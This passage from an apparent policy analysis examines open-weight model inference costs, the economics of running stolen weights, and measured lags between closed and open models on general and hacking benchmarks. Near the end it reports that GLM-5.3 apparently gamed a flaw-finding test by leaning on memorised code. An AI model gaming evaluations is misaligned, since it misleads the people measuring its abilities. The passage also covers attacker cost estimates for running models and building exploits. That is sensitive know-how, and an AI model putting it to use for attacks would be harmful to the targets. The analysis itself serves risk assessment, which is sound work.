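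Epoch AI's series and Zhu's index record the combined effect of these causes. Gundlach and colleagues try to separate them by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. They assume that an open-weight model's price stays close to the cost of running it, because anyone with suitable chips can host one. A fall in that price should then reflect better technology rather than smaller margins. Dividing that fall by the fall in hardware prices leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. They estimate the effect of competition by dividing the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones.

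For example, in round numbers, if chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for earlier years, and algorithms improve 3-fold, the price of running an open-weight model falls 4.2-fold a year. If the price of closed models falls 6-fold over the same year, the remaining factor of 1.4 comes from smaller margins.

The factor of 3 is what remains after accounting for the other causes, so it includes anything the method can't identify. Gundlach and colleagues include in this factor better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model's weights for each token. It would also include improvements in serving software. None of these studies can separate the savings due to smaller models from those due to better serving.

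Nils Lehr, another reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices. A thief who runs stolen weights would not get these subsidies. Zhu also cautions that posted prices may be far from costs.

### What open-weight hosting does to prices

Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model. The investment firm a16z argued in 2024 that low-cost hosts of models from Meta and Mistral, a French developer, had reduced margins throughout the industry. The firm invests in AI companies, so it is not a neutral observer, but its argument is plausible because sellers of an identical product have little to compete on except price and service.

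Some price cuts don't come from better models. DeepSeek's V2 cost 46 percent less in 2024 than at its release months earlier, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. If the model stayed the same, only cheaper serving or a smaller margin can explain the cut. Gundlach and colleagues also found a sudden drop in the price of closed models with middling scores on GPQA Diamond. They suspect competition caused it, because open-weight models had no similar price drop.

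Zhu's monthly data suggest that sellers seldom change existing prices in response to a new rival. When DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, entered the data in February 2025, it accounted for about a third of that month's fall in the index. Models already on sale moved the index by only 0.2 percent. Other sellers may have responded later with cheaper new models, but the data can't show whether they would have launched those anyway.

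By November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle part of the market on GPQA Diamond, while closed models had the highest scores. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier companies are also cutting the cost of older levels of capability. This argument works for customers with lawful uses, who can choose either kind of model, but it applies much less to misuse, because the cheap closed models still have safeguards. Someone whose requests those safeguards block has to pay for an open-weight model, even if a closed one is cheaper.

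### Rival estimates of algorithmic progress

Prices measure what users pay to run a model. How soon another developer can train an equivalent model depends on training costs. Estimates of how fast better methods reduce these costs range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The lowest figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing language models needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The study covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages of training have since become an important source of new abilities.

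In late 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues combined many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and estimated the gain from better methods at about 6-fold a year, with wide uncertainty. To separate that gain from the effect of more computing, they had to estimate how much capability extra computing adds. That estimate used only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, and the 6-fold figure is sensitive to it. A more direct check in the paper's appendix gave values from 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about 10.

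In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, used a method close to that check to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so any single figure is highly uncertain. The researcher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

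These estimates partly measure different things. The last one measures catch-up, the rate at which followers can reproduce what a leader has already done. Because followers can learn from the leader's example, methods and outputs, catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, and the estimates can differ without contradicting each other.

A critic objected that a few wasteful models produced the high catch-up figure. The critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a level is wasteful, the next one looks like a big advance even when it uses ordinary techniques. The critic also took the huge spread between levels as evidence that the method was unreliable.

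The researcher recalculated the figures without either model. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models did not drive the result, but noted that the average had still dropped considerably, probably because of Grok 3 alone. Other objections remain. Later models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, and some are cheaper to train but reason for longer each time they run. Even so, the critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up and forecast the equivalent of about 13-fold over the next year, close to the researcher's 20-fold.

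The median of 16-fold is therefore easier to defend than 60-fold, at least for models that rivals can use and study. If the replication formula uses 16 instead of 3, someone with a tenth of the budget waits ten months instead of 2.1 years, not counting gains from cheaper chips. The rate should be lower for a capability that a developer uses only internally, because followers have less to learn from.

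### What public prices leave out

All the price series use lawful public prices. A large customer may pay less than the list price, and an attacker whose account a provider has closed can't buy at that price. The lowest price may come from a company that runs its chips day and night for thousands of customers, while someone secretly using a stolen model may leave the machines idle for much of the day.

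Few price series cover tasks that are themselves dangerous. GPQA Diamond includes doctoral-level biology and chemistry, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a pathogen. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair software, not attack it, and Gundlach and colleagues had less data for it than for their other benchmarks. Rates of price decline vary so much between benchmarks, and between performance levels on the same benchmark, that the rate for science questions is a poor guide to how fast the price of a cyberattack falls. To measure this directly, someone would have to choose a dangerous task, test each new open-weight model on it and publish the cost per success.

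None of the series isolates the effect of a leak. Reputable hosts are unlikely to list a stolen model, so its price would probably be missing from the data. Zhu's prices start in February 2024 and Gundlach and colleagues' in April 2024, so neither series covers the LLaMA leak of 2023. Stanford's GPT-3.5 figures span that leak, but they give only a starting price and a final price, which isn't enough to separate the leak's effect from that of open releases and ordinary price cuts in the same two years.

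## What it takes to run a downloaded model

Running a downloaded model requires memory for the weights and the model's working data, and processors that produce answers fast enough to be useful. It also requires someone who can keep the system running and software that divides the work among the processors. The software is mostly free, so memory usually determines which machines can run the model.

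### How much memory a model needs

The size of a weights file is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

where the parameters are the numbers in the file and a bit is one binary digit. At 16 bits per parameter, a common choice, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes. Quantisation to 4 bits shrinks the same model to 15 gigabytes by rounding each number to one of only 16 values. Rounding can make the model less accurate. Developers limit the damage by rounding during training as well, so that the model adapts to it, or by storing the most sensitive parts with more bits.

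Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the largest models anyone can download. The company announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, which makes 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take at least 18 of them. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take 70.

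The real file is somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, and it raises the minimum to 20 chips. The 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and Moonshot AI probably stores some parts of the model at higher precision.

Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts design contains 896 small subnetworks called experts. For each token, the model selects 16 of them, along with two that are always active. Each token passes through 104 billion parameters, less than 4 percent of the model's 2.8 trillion, which takes much less computation than using them all. This does not reduce the memory requirement, because the next token may need different experts and the machine must be able to access any of them quickly.

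A model also needs memory for the intermediate results it stores for every token it has read or written in a conversation, so memory use grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Kimi K3 can handle about a million tokens at once, but Lambda's instructions for running it cap each request at 49,152 tokens.

### What an hour and a million tokens cost

Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, in two servers joined by a fast network. It sent 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. The servers generated 298 tokens a second, or 1,492 a second if input tokens are counted too. Each answer took nine seconds on average to begin and then arrived at about nine tokens a second.

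The H100, an older chip than the B200, rents for about $2 to $12 an hour, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for an H100 booked and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). A B200 probably costs more, but at the same price, Lambda's 16 B200s would cost $95.52 an hour. They generate 1.07 million tokens an hour, so a million output tokens would cost about $89. Counting input tokens as well, a million tokens would cost about $18.

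Specialists can process tokens far faster than Lambda did in its test, which works out at 93 tokens a second per chip. In *Running Kimi K3 on B200*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured 3,976 tokens a second on each B200, counting input and output, and puts the cost at 12 to 18 cents per million tokens.

| Set-up | Price per chip-hour | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
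|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda's test, at Amazon's H100 rate | $5.97 | 93 | $17.79 |
| Lambda's test, at SemiAnalysis's highest rate | $2.60 | 93 | $7.75 |
| SemiAnalysis's test | $2.60 | 3,976 | $0.18 |

The top and bottom rows differ almost a hundredfold. The hourly rate accounts for only a factor of 2.3, and a small customer may not be able to get SemiAnalysis's rates, which come from its own model of cloud costs. The rest comes from throughput, but the tests used different workloads. SemiAnalysis ran a coding agent's tasks, in which successive requests usually repeat most of the same text, so a server can reuse its earlier work. Lambda used random text and only 32 requests at a time. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much skilled tuning saves.

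The cost also depends on the type of chip. For the H200, an improved version of the H100, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives only 70 tokens a second per chip and a cost of $4.85 per million tokens, about 40 times the lowest B200 cost. The H200 result is the same at every speed per user, which suggests it is based on very few measurements. Even so, someone who can get only older chips should expect to pay considerably more per token.

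Renting GPUs doesn't always get cheaper, either. By spring 2026, H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent as demand for AI services grew, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

Rented chips cost money even when idle, so someone who uses them only a tenth of the time pays ten times as much per token. For a short job, the total bill matters more than the cost per token. A day on Lambda's set-up would produce up to 26 million tokens of output and cost $2,292 at Amazon's H100 rate, which many individuals could afford once.

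They would still need someone to set up and run the servers. Lambda publishes its configuration files and commands, which use vLLM, a free program for serving models. The operator has to adapt them to the local storage and network, and if the settings are wrong, the two servers freeze the first time they exchange data. Someone used to managing server clusters could follow the instructions, but a novice would probably have to hire help or use a model that someone else is already running.

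### What runs on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it takes for the performance of the best models to reach a single gaming card. The most powerful card in the study, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that fits on such a card, using

memory = weights + working data + software overhead

It assumed 4-bit models, which in practice need about 0.54 bytes per parameter. It also allowed 6.6 gigabytes for the working data of an 8,000-token text and 2 gigabytes for overhead. These are binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than the gigabytes listed on the packaging. This gave a model size limit of about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 and 28 billion for its predecessor, the RTX 4090.

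The researchers then collected the scores of the best open-weight models below those limits and of the best models of any size. They fitted a straight line through each group's scores over time and took the average distance between the lines as the lag. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. It was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people vote for the model's answer they prefer. The first three results are not independent, because the index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

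Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models may do better on tests than in use, and the lag in real work may be somewhat longer. The 8,000-token assumption also favours home machines. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which raises the working data to about 15 gigabytes. By the same formula, the RTX 5090's limit would then fall from 40 to about 25 billion parameters. But the study also left out models that keep some of their weights in the computer's ordinary memory and models compressed below 4 bits, which makes the lag look longer than it has to be. Both are possible at some loss of speed or quality.

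At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that any frontier capability would probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. The study doesn't support such a broad claim, because it measured averages on general tests. A capability that depends on very long texts or a lot of stored knowledge could take longer to fit on one card.

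Epoch AI has not listed an update among its later work on open models. The nearest substitute is *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face that tracks the best open-weight model that fits on Apple's most expensive laptop. From May 2024 to May 2026, the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, while the best model's score rose from 10 to 47 on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index.

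Much of that capability also fits on a gaming card. Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, scored 46 and takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. Eight months earlier, the best model for the laptop scored 33 and took up 63 gigabytes. The scores come from full-precision versions, and the article estimates that the 4-bit copies people run at home usually score 1 to 3 points lower. It compares the laptop models only with one another and with the growth of chip technology, so it doesn't show whether their lag behind closed models has changed since 2025.

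The largest open models are now far too big for home machines. Kimi K3's file is almost 50 times as large as an RTX 5090's memory, and fitting it on the 128-gigabyte laptop would require storing each parameter in about a third of a bit. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the experts to 2.5 bits per parameter and still needs a server with eight H200 chips. The person in Toner's example, who has eight chips at home, could therefore run a compressed copy of Kimi K3, but hardly anyone owns such a server.

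A patient user could keep the weights on a disk and load only the parameters used for each token. At 4 bits each, the 104 billion active parameters take up 52 gigabytes. A fast consumer disk reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take around seven seconds and a 2,000-token answer about four hours. Keeping the most used parameters in memory would speed this up, but a coding agent that has to write millions of tokens would still be impractical.

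So a household has to wait until a smaller model matches Kimi K3, and estimates of that wait are little more than guesses. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about running AI locally, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, another large open model, in roughly 18 months. That is longer than the 6 to 12 months in Epoch AI's study, even though Osman's forecast starts from an open model and not from the closed frontier.

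### Renting, and who can still say no

Few people need to wait for home hardware that can run the model, because they can rent hardware instead. They can rent a server by the hour and load the weights onto it, as in Lambda's example. They can also send requests to a third-party host, a company that runs an open-weight model and charges for the answers. Customers of a host don't need their own chips, a copy of the weights or an engineer.

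Providers can start hosting a model as soon as its weights are released. Umans, a small provider, offered Kimi K3 from its release without any deal with Moonshot AI, according to its *Kimi K3 from day zero*. One of its set-ups uses 16 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and it rents some of its servers from Amazon. Nvidia also lists Kimi K3 in its model catalogue.

Hosts are cheap for small users because many customers share the same chips. If a host can process a million tokens for $0.18 and charges three times that, a customer with a million-token job pays $0.54. The same customer would pay $95.52 to rent Lambda's 16 chips for an hour.

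Each of these companies can also refuse service. A host receives the text of every request, so it can filter dangerous ones, keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. Those safeguards would still work if the weights were changed, because the customer can't access the host's software. A company that rents out whole servers normally knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much data they send, but not what they ask the model. It could check customers' identities and cut off those it finds breaking the law.

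Developers have some influence over hosts too. According to Lambda, Kimi K3's licence is permissive but has a clause on companies that sell the model as a service. A licence like this is easier to enforce against a company with a public website than against an anonymous downloader.

These controls are incomplete. A host that wants customers may choose not to filter, and a customer rejected by one host can try another in a different country or rent a bare server. Someone with their own chips, whether bought legally or smuggled, needs neither a host nor a rented server. Sixteen chips are hard to pick out among the many thousands in a large data centre, and a renter who uses them for a day looks much like any other customer. Such controls would mainly affect people with little money or technical skill, who depend most on hosts.

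### Does heavy inference make stolen weights less useful?

Having a model's file might not help much if the model costs enough to run, a possibility the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Developers used to improve models mainly by spending more on training. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, they have also improved results by spending more on inference (running the model), for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers.

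Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while the inference spent on each task grows a hundredfold. Inference would then be the main expense for a thief who uses the model on a large scale. Ord concludes that heavy inference would somewhat reduce the value of stolen weights, and the risks and benefits of open ones, and would make access to computing power more important. His earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the same claim without the word "somewhat".

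The invented example from the section on economic theory shows that the argument applies more to users with many tasks than to those with few. In that example, running the model cost $2 per task, and a firm with 10,000 tasks paid $70,000 to use a leaked copy, including $50,000 for setup. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the firm pays $2.05 million. Many firms that could afford $70,000 can't afford that. The bill for someone with only ten tasks rises much less, from $50,020 to $52,000.

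Many kinds of misuse resemble the ten-task case. A fraudster who writes to millions of people needs cheap inference, but an attacker may need only one working method. Ord himself makes an exception for someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon, who wants high performance on a few questions and can spend heavily on each. He adds that inference scaling could make such misuse easier, since it lets more models reach the required level.

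According to a rule of thumb in his earlier version, using ten times as much computing power to answer a question improves results about as much as training the model with five times as much. Using 100 times as much on a question is therefore like using a model trained with about 25 times as much. An attacker might be able to use a weaker model that anyone can download instead of stealing a better one. In practice, the gains often level off, and getting past that point can take expert work.

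Extra inference also helps most when the answer is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Ord's exception therefore applies more strongly to attacks on software than to his own example of biological weapons. A program can test thousands of attempted attacks automatically, but a novice has no quick way to tell which of many laboratory instructions is right.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. They worked from the developers' repairs, which can become public before users receive the update and show where the flaws are. Each attack needs only one click from the victim, and an attacker could use it against many people until the update arrives. A poor attacker could raise $1,000, but the researchers were experienced and had the repairs to guide them. Finding an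 unknown flaw, or doing the work without their skills, could cost much more.

Falling prices weaken Ord's argument further, though more slowly for someone running a stolen model. Suppose an attack needs 100 times as much inference and so costs $100,000 instead of $1,000. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and at that rate the cost would return to $1,000 in two to three years. But much of that decline comes from new models that do the same job with less computing, which doesn't help a thief who keeps using the same stolen file. If the thief's costs fall only as chips improve, by the factor of 1.4 a year that Pilz and colleagues cite, the same drop takes almost 14 years. Better serving software would shorten this, as the wide range of costs for Kimi K3 suggests. Even so, an attacker who can't afford to run a stolen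 model today will probably get the capability sooner from a later, more efficient open model than by waiting for the stolen one to become cheap.

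## Measured delays between closed and open models

The open-model lag measures how long someone who can't get or run a restricted model has to wait for an open one that does the same job. To calculate it, an analyst takes an open-weight model's score on a test and finds the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high. The lag at release is the time between that date and the release of the open model's weights.

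*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's common scale for models of different years. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared over the next month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

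Comparing scores on a single day shows how far apart two models are, but not how long outsiders had to wait for a capability. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 31 points, or 8 percent, lower. The size of the gap depends on the scale. On Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index, the same two models scored 65 and 47, a difference of 28 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The score gap also jumps whenever a company releases a better closed model, while the time lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

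### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI measured the delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Between January 2023 and October 2025, open models reached a given score on average 3.5 months after closed ones, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it was not significantly worse. DeepSeek-V2, for example, came out about 14 months after GPT-4 and counted as equal to it, with a score of 125 against 126. The lag varied widely and sometimes disappeared. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

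For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

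The 5 percent rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Because the two uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, the models could count as equal under the 5 percent rule, but they would not under the strict rule.

The increase from 3.5 to 4 months is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and the later study also counts the wait for the next open model, which added 29 days to the lag in Raschka's example. But both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and that closed developers don't always release their best models.

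A forum analysis from 2026 compares how far open models lag behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. About 110 such measurements gave a recent lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

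The delay measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. Some testers run Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models reach thresholds early. Few benchmarks cover every model, so the analysts had to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner.

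The US government's tests also show longer lags than Epoch AI's index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, combines results from many tasks using item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of completing a task by ten, so a 50 percent chance would become 91 percent.

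CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI (2026) had estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April.

The variation in GLM-5.2's test results supports the concern about public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, it scored 75 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 42 and 61. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91 percent on the science exam GPQA Diamond, but a test can't measure the gap between leading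 models when they all score close to the maximum.

### The lag in cyberattacks

General ability poorly predicts when open models will gain a particular dangerous capability, so some testers measure such capabilities separately. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest require a specialist with more than ten years' practice. At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

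The open models were further behind on long attacks. AISI tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model that gets stuck can't carry out a certain attack or can't sustain a long plan.

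AISI used both kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in separate cyber tests, which put it four months behind in hacking, compared with six months in general ability.

Kimi K3's weak point was hacking. By Raschka's count, the model was 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). But it did much worse when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code the attacker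 chooses, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, because ExploitBench gives credit for earlier stages of an attack. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can complete the last stage.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. The two institutes call their assessment preliminary and don't estimate the lag in months.

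In October 2026, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier. The lag can be shorter on a single task. In Anthropic's Chrome test, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview within about five months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

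Another test of GLM-5.3 suggests a longer lag. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multistage attacks, and that it completed three of them at least once. Irregular had seen a similar progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is hard to tell whether relying on memory distorts the lag.

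None of these studies measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in helping someone make a biological weapon. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but it checked only whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

| Source | Open models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Jan 2023–Oct 2025 | General ability | 3.5 months on average |
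| Epoch AI | Jan–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| Forum analysis | Up to 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Forum analysis | Up to 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
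| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the delay can differ severalfold even for one model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in CAISI's tests and five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. It was 2.2 months behind in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a chart by the GitHub user yaroslavvb based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

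Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Developers have put a great deal of work into coding, and open models may take longer to catch up on more unusual skills. Epoch AI tests whether models can reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, and found open models about seven months behind on this test. The best score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

Tuning to public benchmarks can also raise a model's score more than its usefulness. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. The forum analysts speculate that even private benchmarks understate how far open models lag in real work, because developers train models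 for the kinds of task that are easy to test, but their data can't confirm this.

Test budgets also affect the comparison. AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is limited by money. One 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run.

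Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and one of the best closed models did so in six of ten. At those rates, nine attempts with Kimi K3 would have a 61 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the closed model. However, one success in ten is too few to estimate the true rate reliably, and a real company might notice the first failed attack. Retries also don't help with a step the model can never complete, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's low price would be of little use to an attacker if the model always stalled at the same step.

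### When the clock starts and stops

These studies mostly measure the delay from a closed model's release, but its developer had the capability before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months (218 days) before releasing it. Epoch AI counted 14 months from GPT-4's release until an open model matched it, so the lag from the end of training was about 21 months.

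Restricted models cause a similar problem, because Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Amazon's open model Ergo came out on 1 December 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. But Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 with cybersecurity safeguards, and Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5's release. If the model was already as capable then, Ergo was 289 days behind. This probably overstates the lag a little, because developers often keep improving a model between the end of training and its release.

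The date when the developer first had the capability matters a great deal for the adaptation buffer, because an earlier date gives the developer extra months to help defenders prepare. If the developer tells nobody, defenders get only the shorter lag that the studies report. The date makes no difference to someone waiting to download a model.

The open release date that marks the end of a lag can also be misleading, because developers of open models don't always publish as soon as they can. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed from April 2026 and released an open version in October, according to The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*. That delay was at least partly Meta's choice, so it is a poor measure of how long the company needed to catch up technically.

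All these figures also describe past lags, since analysts can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. They may be a poor guide when a closed model has just made an unusually large advance. AISI, for example, warns that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

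Several records suggest that the gap between closed and open models is narrowing. On yaroslavvb's chart, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024, while recent open leaders have been 2 to 3.5 months behind. AISI's range for the delay fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. In November 2025, NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. By the following summer, CAISI found in tests that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking.

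Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones roughly halves with each era of language models. They define three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in six months.

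Three eras are very few for a trend, and the researchers chose the benchmarks and models themselves. Matching the first closed model of an era also doesn't mean matching the latest. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one. If an open model takes 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, several newer closed models may be out by then. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. He thought the gap had shrunk in months, but added that "the months are denser now" because closed models improve so much in each one.

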